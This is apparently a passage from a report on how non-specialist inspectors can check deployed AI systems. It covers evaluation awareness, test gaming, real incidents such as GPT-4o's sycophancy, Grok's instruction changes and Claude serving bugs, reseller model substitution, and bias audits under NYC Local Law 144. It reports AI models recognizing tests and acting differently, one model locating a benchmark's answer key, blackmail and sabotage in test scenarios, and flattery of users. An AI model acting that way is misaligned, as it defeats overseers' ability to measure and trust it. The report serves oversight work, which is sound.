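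Between 11 and 15 percent of responses from the unmodified Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned being tested. The figure was 75 percent when 100 harmful exchanges preceded each question, and that condition produced no drift. A model that behaved well because it recognized the test would also have shown no drift, and Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison. Kaplan still takes the lack of drift as some reassurance that recognition didn't shape the results.

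Many of the negative findings rely on what models say about being tested, which is a poor guide to what they do. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code differently during tests. After they removed every mention of testing that they could detect from the models' reasoning, two models still behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use, by 7.0 and 65.3 points. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes recognizing a test from saying so and from acting on it.

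The size of the gap is what's useful to an inspector, whatever causes it. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behavior under test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, and the limit is 10 percent. If the differential is −20 points, the model schemes in 25 percent of ordinary cases, so a system that should fail has passed. They also prove that an average over both kinds of conditions can't reveal the gap, because two systems can both misbehave in half of all cases even if one does so equally often in both conditions and the other only when it isn't being tested. An inspector could estimate the gap for simple behaviors by making each request twice, once in the checklist's wording and once as a customer would.

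### What a published checklist gives away

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, by their unusually specific style. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

A fixed, published checklist would make the test questions much easier to recognize, even if they were worded naturally. The provider could match them word for word, later models could encounter them in training, and any system with web search could look them up. Car inspection avoids this problem because publishing a brake limit does not help worn brakes pass.

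Operators still need to know what an inspection requires of them. A regulator could publish the topics, marking rules, pass mark and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions secret.

### Training on the test

Even without cheating, a developer can make a test less informative by fixing the failures it reveals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

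The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the training examples also explained why the good behavior was right, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of these examples. But training on scenarios like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

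They then used training data less like the test, teaching the model to give good advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The model matched the best test result with about a twenty-eighth as much training data and did better on an automated audit. Two models that both score 1 percent could therefore behave quite differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

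Kaplan describes a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). After safety training on chat-style prompts, a misaligned model looked fine in chat tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it could take actions.

An operator can do much the same without training the model. If a chatbot fails three refund questions, the operator can paste the three correct answers into its standing instructions. The chatbot will then pass the same test, but it may still answer other refund questions incorrectly. To find out whether the operator fixed the underlying fault, an inspector has to ask new questions.

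### New questions and comparable scores

The usual defense is to draw questions at random from a large secret bank, but they don't stay secret for long because every inspection sends some of them to the provider's servers. Suppose the bank has 3,000 questions and each inspection uses 300. Each question then has a 90 percent chance of being left out of any one inspection, so after 30 inspections only about 4 percent (0.9³⁰) would remain unused. If the inspected products all run on one company's model, that company could by then have collected the other 96 percent.

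Replacing the questions makes scores harder to compare. After the preliminary run, Kaplan wrote new questions for self-interest and oversight. The effect of fully harmful training on the self-interest score was about 18 points with the old questions and 12 with the new ones. The interval for the old estimate ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible. Kaplan had also chosen these topics because they had shown the clearest shifts, and so expected a smaller effect the second time. Still, an inspector who saw only the two figures might think the system had improved.

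Drawing questions at random from one bank keeps scores comparable on average but adds noise. With an error rate of about 5 percent and a new set of 300 questions for each test, two scores must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

Mixing old and new questions would let an inspector compare results with earlier inspections and check for gaming. Suppose the inspector asks 150 old questions and 150 new ones of the same difficulty, and the system gets 2 of the old ones and 12 of the new ones wrong. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time, so the operator or provider has probably prepared for the old questions. Specialists would have to establish beforehand that the two sets are equally difficult. They could test this on open-weight models running on their own machines, so that no provider sees the new questions.

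### Which behaviors a standard test can measure

Standard tests work best for required disclosures, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Anyone can judge whether the disclosure was made, and a system trained to make it whenever users need to know is obeying the rule. The inspector should use an ordinary account and vary the opening message, in case the system discloses this only in response to the published wording.

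Refusals of plainly harmful requests are also easy to score, and the total number of refusals stays fairly stable when the requests are reworded. A short test can catch a large drop in the refusal rate, such as the 31-point drop after Qwen was trained on harmless medical data, but not a drop of a few points. A system may refuse more often when it recognizes that it is being tested, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

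Inspectors can measure accuracy on fixed tasks objectively if they have an answer key, but old questions become less useful as systems learn or look up the answers. If the inspector has ruled out a change in format, a lower score on the same questions shows that behavior has changed. When the questions are published, a score may rise only because the system has encountered them before.

Flattery led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025, but it is harder to test because scores depend heavily on how users phrase things, and deciding whether praise is excessive takes judgment. A checklist can cover one part of it: the inspector asks a question with a known answer, objects to the correct reply, and records whether the system abandons it. Kaplan's preliminary run included such questions, but they wouldn't detect excessive praise, such as a chatbot praising a terrible business plan.

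A short test will usually miss rare harms unless specialists already know which questions to ask. Once those questions are public, a provider can fix the model's answers to them without fixing its answers to related questions.

Standard tests are least suited to behavior that depends on being unobserved, because the test may remove that condition. Under the scheme of Vishwarupe and colleagues, a claim that a system can do something remains valid when its behavior differs between tests and ordinary use, but a claim that it rarely does so in ordinary use may be the opposite of the truth. An inspector who catches a system deceiving a user has a valid finding, but a system that behaves honestly in all 300 cases may have recognized the inspection.

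## How real changes in deployed AI systems were found

The experiments on change detectors and behavioral tests mostly used faults that researchers had created. Companies have also broken widely used products, and a few have published detailed accounts of how it happened. These accounts show how long real faults lasted, who noticed them, and what an inspector visiting monthly or yearly would have had to do to find them.

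### Sudden changes that many users saw

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

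OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Automated tests of math, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its published rules for the model discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the user data were positive.

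The only check that picked up the problem was a hunch from experienced testers who had spent a lot of time with each new model. This is difficult to turn into a checklist item, because a box for "something seemed wrong" on an inspector's form would be a poor substitute for that experience.

Tying inspections to announced releases would not have helped either, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so inspecting after each one would have meant a visit about every ten weeks.

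Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong at least three times in 2025 because of its standing instructions. In February, an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users found the line because xAI let them read the instructions, and that the company removed it after they pointed it out.

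On May 14, someone bypassed xAI's review process and changed the instructions of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. It stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish its standing instructions and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

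The third fault began on the night of July 7, when an update to other code brought back some old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

A single question might have exposed the May fault if the inspector had asked it on X during those few hours. The July fault was harder to reproduce because the views in Grok's replies came partly from earlier posts in the same thread, which a checklist of separate questions lacks.

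Reading the instructions is a good check when the problem is as obvious as it was in February. The lines responsible in July looked much more harmless, and xAI had to experiment with removing instructions to find which ones caused the problem. A separate piece of code had added those lines, so an inspector would need to see the complete text the model receives, which may differ from the text the company publishes.

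### Faults that reached only some users

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 were much less visible. The company runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, and three separate faults in the serving software overlapped. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces one of them to August 5, when the system began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 made this more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

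The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight days. The third fault sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users noticed faults in Claude before Anthropic understood them. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the faults. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations missed them because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the scores barely fell. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

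An inspector with 300 questions would have had the same difficulty. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong server, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one of 300 separate requests did. But probably only two or three would, and their answers might still be acceptable. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. If the inspector asked the 300 questions in ten long conversations, the chance of encountering the fault would fall to about 8 percent.

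Even the peak would have been hard to measure. If misrouting raised the error rate on affected requests from 5 to 15 percent, and 16 percent of requests were affected, the overall error rate would have risen from 5 to 6.6 percent. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 3,300 questions before the fault and another 3,300 during the peak, which lasted an hour. The stray Thai characters would have been easier to detect, since anyone can check for them, but only if they appeared in the sample.

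The service an inspector used to reach Sonnet 4 would have mattered more than the number of questions they asked. People could also reach the model through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to McAllister, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. An inspector using Google's service could have passed the model in good faith while many programmers were having trouble with it.

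Claude Code had a different set of problems in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
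- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The forgetting bug had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many of the staff weren't using the public version, and even when they tested it, an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions.

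Users meanwhile collected their own evidence. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them exchanging anecdotes, test results and prompts a week before Anthropic gave its explanation. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 stored session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or changing a file) and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

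A monthly inspector would have had a good chance of finding the first change by reading the settings, and Anthropic had told users about it in the program. Asking a checklist of questions one after another would not have revealed the second change, but an inspector who took a long break in the middle of a session might have triggered it. The third change was a new sentence in the standing instructions, which an inspector could have found in a minute by comparing them with an approved copy. The inspector would have had little reason to object to it, because Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop. If that means a fall from 80 to 77 percent, confirming it would take about 2,900 questions in each period.

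None of the three changes affected the API, so an inspector who tested the models through it would have missed them. Many of the detectors described earlier require testing through the API.

### Resellers that serve a different model

In those cases the provider wanted to fix the fault, but some resellers may not. *Real Money, Fake Models* examines "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to well-known models, often in countries where the makers don't offer it. The researchers identified 17 of them, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones between September and December 2025. All three offered the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints to compare with the official services.

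The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of queries and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46 percent, matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine models and missed 5 percent of substitutes, so false alarms are unlikely to explain many of the eleven mismatches. The researchers call such a mismatch a deceptive model claim, but they didn't establish that anyone intended to deceive.

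All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check, but they answered only about 37 percent of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official service. The researchers suggest that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. An inspector could usually detect a gap that large by giving both services about 20 exam questions with an answer key. By contrast, a short performance check could easily have passed the two suspect versions of GPT-5, which scored only 2 to 8 points below the real one on a math competition.

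The resellers' versions sometimes gave safer answers than the official models and sometimes more harmful ones. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised in various ways and had another model score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one disguise, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. With another, the official GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 and one reseller's version 0.04. An inspector who tested a reseller's version could therefore judge the official model to be safer or more dangerous than it is.

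Nobody knows when the substitutions began. They could have lasted for months, which would give even a yearly inspector a fair chance of finding them. But the resellers were short-lived, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Checking whether a registered company runs a service requires no knowledge of AI and is one of the study's recommended checks. Several other resellers had begun to display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, which an inspector should not accept as evidence.

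### Input drift in medical imaging

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of input drift in a breast cancer screening system that de Vries and colleagues evaluated. A small software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images. The AI model had not changed, but its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled. The remedy was to reset the threshold at which the system recommends a recall.

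An inspector might have found this drift by asking whether anyone had updated the scanners, or by having a clerk count recalls. Last year's images would not have revealed it. If the recall rate rose from its normal 3 percent to 9 percent, comparing about 240 women screened before the update with 240 screened after it would usually show the difference.

Measuring accuracy takes much longer. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a group of 240 includes one or two cases, far too few to show whether the system is missing more cancers. Follow-up tests would show that many of the extra recalls were unnecessary, but only later. The evaluation by De Vries and colleagues was retrospective, so it doesn't show whether routine monitoring of accuracy would have revealed the problem in time.

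Recall rates can also change for good reasons. Many screening programs stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and when they resumed, the share of women with cancer rose sharply because of the backlog. A system that recalled more women then may have been working properly. An inspector who finds a change in the rate should therefore call in a specialist to find the cause.

Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, distinguish three kinds of drift. In covariate drift, the inputs change, as with the scanner. In target drift, the condition becomes more or less common, or hospitals label it differently. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, for example when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria. Software can often detect covariate drift from the inputs alone, as in ETSI's sales-forecasting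 example. Concept drift is harder for a non-specialist to detect because last year's answer key may no longer be correct. A fall in accuracy may show that something has changed, but any of the three kinds of drift could have caused it.

### What practitioners say blocks monitoring

The people who run AI systems report many of the same difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and government. It is a collection of opinions and doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

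Participants said they often didn't know what to monitor and had no agreed baselines or thresholds for deciding when a system had changed too much. They also lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against. In live use, these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs may be scattered across many machines, and reading them can violate users' privacy, as Anthropic found. Customer surveys are a weak substitute because customers tend to answer them only when unhappy.

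Some of the obstacles are commercial, since monitoring costs money and companies have little incentive to report incidents or share information that could embarrass them. One participant warned that an organization without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". An inspectorate runs the same risk if it treats a completed checklist as proof that a system is in order.

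Workshop participants did not agree on how often to check. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also asked whether the timing should depend on the calendar, on events or on both.

### Timing and access

The published cases suggest that a calendar alone is a poor way to decide when to inspect. The percentages below are the chances that a visit at a random time in each month or year would have happened while the fault was present.

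| Fault | Duration | Yearly visit | Monthly visit | What the inspector would also have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | About 5 days | 1% | 16% | A test for flattery |
| Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | Access through X |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | 0.2% | 2% | Questions within existing threads |
| Claude misrouting | 30 days | 8% | 99% | Thousands of questions through an affected service |
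| Claude Code, less reasoning | 34 days | 9% | 100% | The approved settings |
| Claude Code, forgetting | 15 days | 4% | 49% | A session left idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | 4 days | 1% | 13% | The approved instructions, or thousands of questions |

The most visible faults were the shortest-lived, because users complained and the company responded. An inspector who visited monthly would almost certainly have been there during the misrouting, but would probably have missed it. Recertification after every change would help with some of these faults, but not with the August 29 traffic change, which Anthropic considered routine.

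These cases are not a fair sample of all faults, because they became public when people noticed them and the companies chose to explain. Faults that last for years without annoying anyone would not appear in the table, and nobody knows how many there are. A yearly inspection is most likely to find faults of this kind. The problems with the resellers and the mammography system come closer to it, since they were uncovered by researchers rather than by complaining users.

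Inspectors could also look for faults that have already ended. Laurenzo could examine Claude Code's past behavior without having tested it at the time, because the session files had recorded it over the whole period. A yearly inspector could ask for dated copies of the standing instructions, the settings and a random sample of conversations from each week. Software could count stray foreign characters, transfers to a human or recalls in those records and show when the counts jumped. This method would have revealed a 16-hour fault only if the sample was large enough, and it depends on the operator keeping complete records, including replies that make it look bad.

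## Checks of deployed AI that non-specialists already make

People with no training in AI already check AI systems in service, mostly by reading documents about them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, is a good test of how well this works. Its yearly bias audits began in July 2023, and students, civil rights researchers and state auditors have since examined the results.

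### Checking the arithmetic of a bias audit

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which was 0.8 for women in the earlier example of a tool that picked 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

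The ratio is uncertain because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 20 more people applied to the same employer and nobody knows their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/120 and the ratio 0.67. If it had selected them all instead, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. An audit that reports 0.8 is therefore consistent with anything from a clear disparity to none.

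Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 83 percent of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the audits gave the number of such applicants, Gerchick and colleagues did the same worst-case calculation and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. That calculation makes the extreme assumption that all the missing people belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28 percent.

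Even without such adjustments, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

A careful clerk could have caught some of the mistakes. The law requires auditors to divide by the highest rate, so an impact ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had divided by another group's rate. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. The law also requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find this date for 86 percent of the audits.

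The choice of data is harder to check. Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few records of real use, and 16 percent of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favor no group except by chance, so the resulting ratios do not measure the hiring tool's behavior. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers often could not tell whether this was the case.

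Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, but the published reports make it hard to tell whether a tool is getting worse. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports also lacked version numbers, so a changed ratio might reflect a new tool, new applicants or a different selection of data. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. An inspector could prevent most of these problems by keeping a copy of each report and rejecting any that lacks a version number or dates for the data.

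### Employers that publish nothing

An inspector can only check an audit that exists. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one of them gives an interview more weight. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it has failed to. An inspector could not have marked 373 of the 391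 employers as either "pass" or "fail".

The published audits may also be an unusually favorable sample. Gerchick and colleagues write that the 13 distinct reports in the students' study contained 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of them above 0.8. (This is consistent with half of all audits having at least one low ratio, since each report contains dozens of them.) According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspect that employers post good results and withhold bad ones. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, but a company's lawyers may consider that less dangerous than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

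Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public register. That would make the audits easier to find, but an employer could still decide that its tool wasn't covered. A more useful rule for inspectors would require every employer that uses hiring software to name it and to state the reason for any exemption it claims. Anyone could then identify a missing entry as a violation.

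### Two reviews of the same companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

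Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in the subject because they write for DCI Consulting, which performs such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

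Both reviews started from the same companies' published audits, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the difference. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have. The result therefore suggests that non-specialists miss a lot when nobody makes them follow the procedure, but it is poor evidence that they can't check a bias audit. If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, its reviewers caught about 6 percent of them. Nobody has established that they were all real, and the department declined to investigate them fully.

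The Comptroller's staff also tested how the city handled complaints, which required no knowledge of AI. They called 311, the city's information line, and tried to report problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few, but the test calls suggest that other complaints may also have failed to reach it.

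The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, strengthen its reviews, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It rejected the recommendations to study why complaints were so rare and to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that violations were widespread. The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots.

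### Duties that anyone can test

Some newer laws concern behavior that a user can see, so an inspector can test the system itself instead of reading about it.

| Duty | Where it applies | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Companion chatbots in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more states to follow in 2027 | Open a conversation and look for the notice |
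| Refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services | The same 12 states | Send a scripted message and look for the referral |
| Remind children to take a break every three hours | California, for users known to be minors, until new rules replace this one in 2027 | Keep a conversation going for more than three hours |
| Let customers speak to a person | Proposed in New York City for automated customer service | Ask for a person and time the wait |

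Companion chatbots can sustain something like a friendship or romance with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws and finds that all 12 require both disclosure and a crisis protocol. Some states require a notice at the start and others require it to be repeated during long conversations, so how an inspector tests for it depends on the state. Washington's law will also require providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human. An inspector can test that by asking "Are you a real person?" at several points in a conversation, including after telling the chatbot to play a human character.

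Other duties require judgment, even though they look like yes-or-no questions. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If an inspector finds no notice, the operator can reply that no reasonable person would have been misled. A duty to show the notice to everyone would be much easier to inspect. The same law requires operators to publish details of their crisis protocol, and an inspector can check the website for these in a few minutes.

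New York City's October 2026 proposal covers ordinary customer service, which most of the companion chatbot laws leave out. A company would commit a deceptive trade practice if it didn't tell consumers at the start that they weren't dealing with a human (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). The rule would cover phone menus as well as chatbots. Violators would pay $525 the first time, $1,050 the second and $3,500 after that (Sundaram 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19.

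A checklist would need more precise terms than some of those in the proposal. Automated systems would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly sending them to menus that don't answer their questions. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect customers with a person quickly if the chatbot can't do what they ask. An inspector can time the transfer but can't tell from that wording whether four minutes is quick enough. Someone would have to set a limit, such as a person answering within five minutes in at least 18 of 20 attempts during business hours. Companies would also have to avoid giving incorrect answers, which an inspector can check only with an answer key for that business.

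The number of attempts matters for these simple duties too. A chatbot that transfers an inspector to a person once may still fail half the time. If the inspector makes twenty requests, spread over different days and accounts, and all of them succeed, the failure rate is below about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Some of the requests should involve matters that cost the company money, because a chatbot may transfer people who ask about opening hours more reliably than people who want a refund.

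### Scripted conversations

An inspector needs more than one message to test whether a chatbot refers users in crisis to a hotline. The easiest case is a user who says plainly that they intend to kill themselves, and the inspector can record whether the reply includes a working hotline number. The test should also include less direct statements, and it should repeat the plain statement late in a long conversation, when the chatbot may respond differently. The inspector should send harmless messages too, such as "this homework is killing me", to catch a chatbot that adds a hotline number to every answer.

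The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further and require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. To test this, the inspector would have to send another worrying message after the first referral and see how the chatbot's response changes. Oregon requires the provider to use "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what the chatbot does next. A clinician would have to judge the provider's plan at type approval, and the inspector could then check whether the chatbot follows it.

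Consumer and child-safety groups test chatbots and talking toys by holding conversations with them, often with an adult playing a child. A transcript of a dangerous answer is good evidence that the product can give one. The share of dangerous answers is much harder to interpret, because testers usually choose messages that are likely to cause trouble. Finding that half the replies to 60 such messages are harmful doesn't show that half the replies to ordinary children are.

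Testers who retest after the company announces a fix should use both the original messages and new ones, in case the company only blocked the phrases in the report. They also need to record the date, the account's age setting and the product version, or nobody will be able to tell what changed.

A California law signed in September 2026 will make it harder for adults to pose as children when using companion chatbots. Operators must determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, chatbots in apps will largely rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For users on the web, proposed state regulations treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient. An inspector who types in a false birth date may therefore get the adult version. The inspector could instead set up a phone with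 a child's account, ask the operator for a test account, or work with a real minor, as in undercover purchases. A test account is the easiest to arrange, but it is also the one the operator can most easily recognize.

Most of the new California duties start on July 1, 2027, and an inspector can check some of them by looking. Operators will have to turn off push notifications and persistent conversation memory by default for children, so an inspector can open a new child's account and look at the settings. To test whether memory is off, the inspector can mention a pet's name in one conversation and ask for it in the next. Operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing or substantially modifying a chatbot. An inspector can confirm that the assessment exists and predates the release, but judging whether it deals properly with severe psychological harm requires a specialist.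 The law also requires independent audits.

An inspector can't easily test one condition in the same law's crisis rule. If the operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An inspector who sees neither can't tell whether the feature is broken or the operator decided that the threat wasn't credible. A regulator could solve this by agreeing with operators on the kinds of message that must always count as credible, while keeping the exact test messages secret.

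### Reconstructing one decision

Conversations reveal little about an AI system that works in the background, such as one that sorts complaints or ranks applicants. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes another test. An examiner picks one recent decision that an AI system influenced, and the organization has to reconstruct that decision from its records within a fixed time. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work.

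The organization has to produce four things:

- a dated trail of what went into the system, what came out, what people changed and what happened next
- a record of the system in force at the time, including the model version, the standing instructions, the important settings and the approval of any material changes
- the main information that influenced the result, and where it came from
- the name of the person responsible, the checks they made, and any later changes with the reasons for them

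Bouzoukas gives the example of a company that uses AI to prioritize customer complaints. An investigator wants to know why the system treated a safety complaint as a low priority. The company can produce an ethics statement and a chart of its committees, but no record connecting the complaint, the system's output and the person who reviewed it. In Bouzoukas's scheme, the company would have to repair its records and take the test again, but the missing record wouldn't prove wrongdoing.

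This is one of the better jobs for a non-specialist because it doesn't require understanding the model. The inspector checks whether the four parts are there, whether the dates are in a possible order, and whether the settings and instructions match the approved version. That comparison would have revealed two of the three Claude Code changes of spring 2026.

The inspector has to choose the case, because an organization that chooses its own will pick one with perfect records. A good way to do this is to submit a complaint under an ordinary name, keep a copy, and ask for the file three months later. The organization can't change the original complaint unnoticed, because the inspector has a copy.

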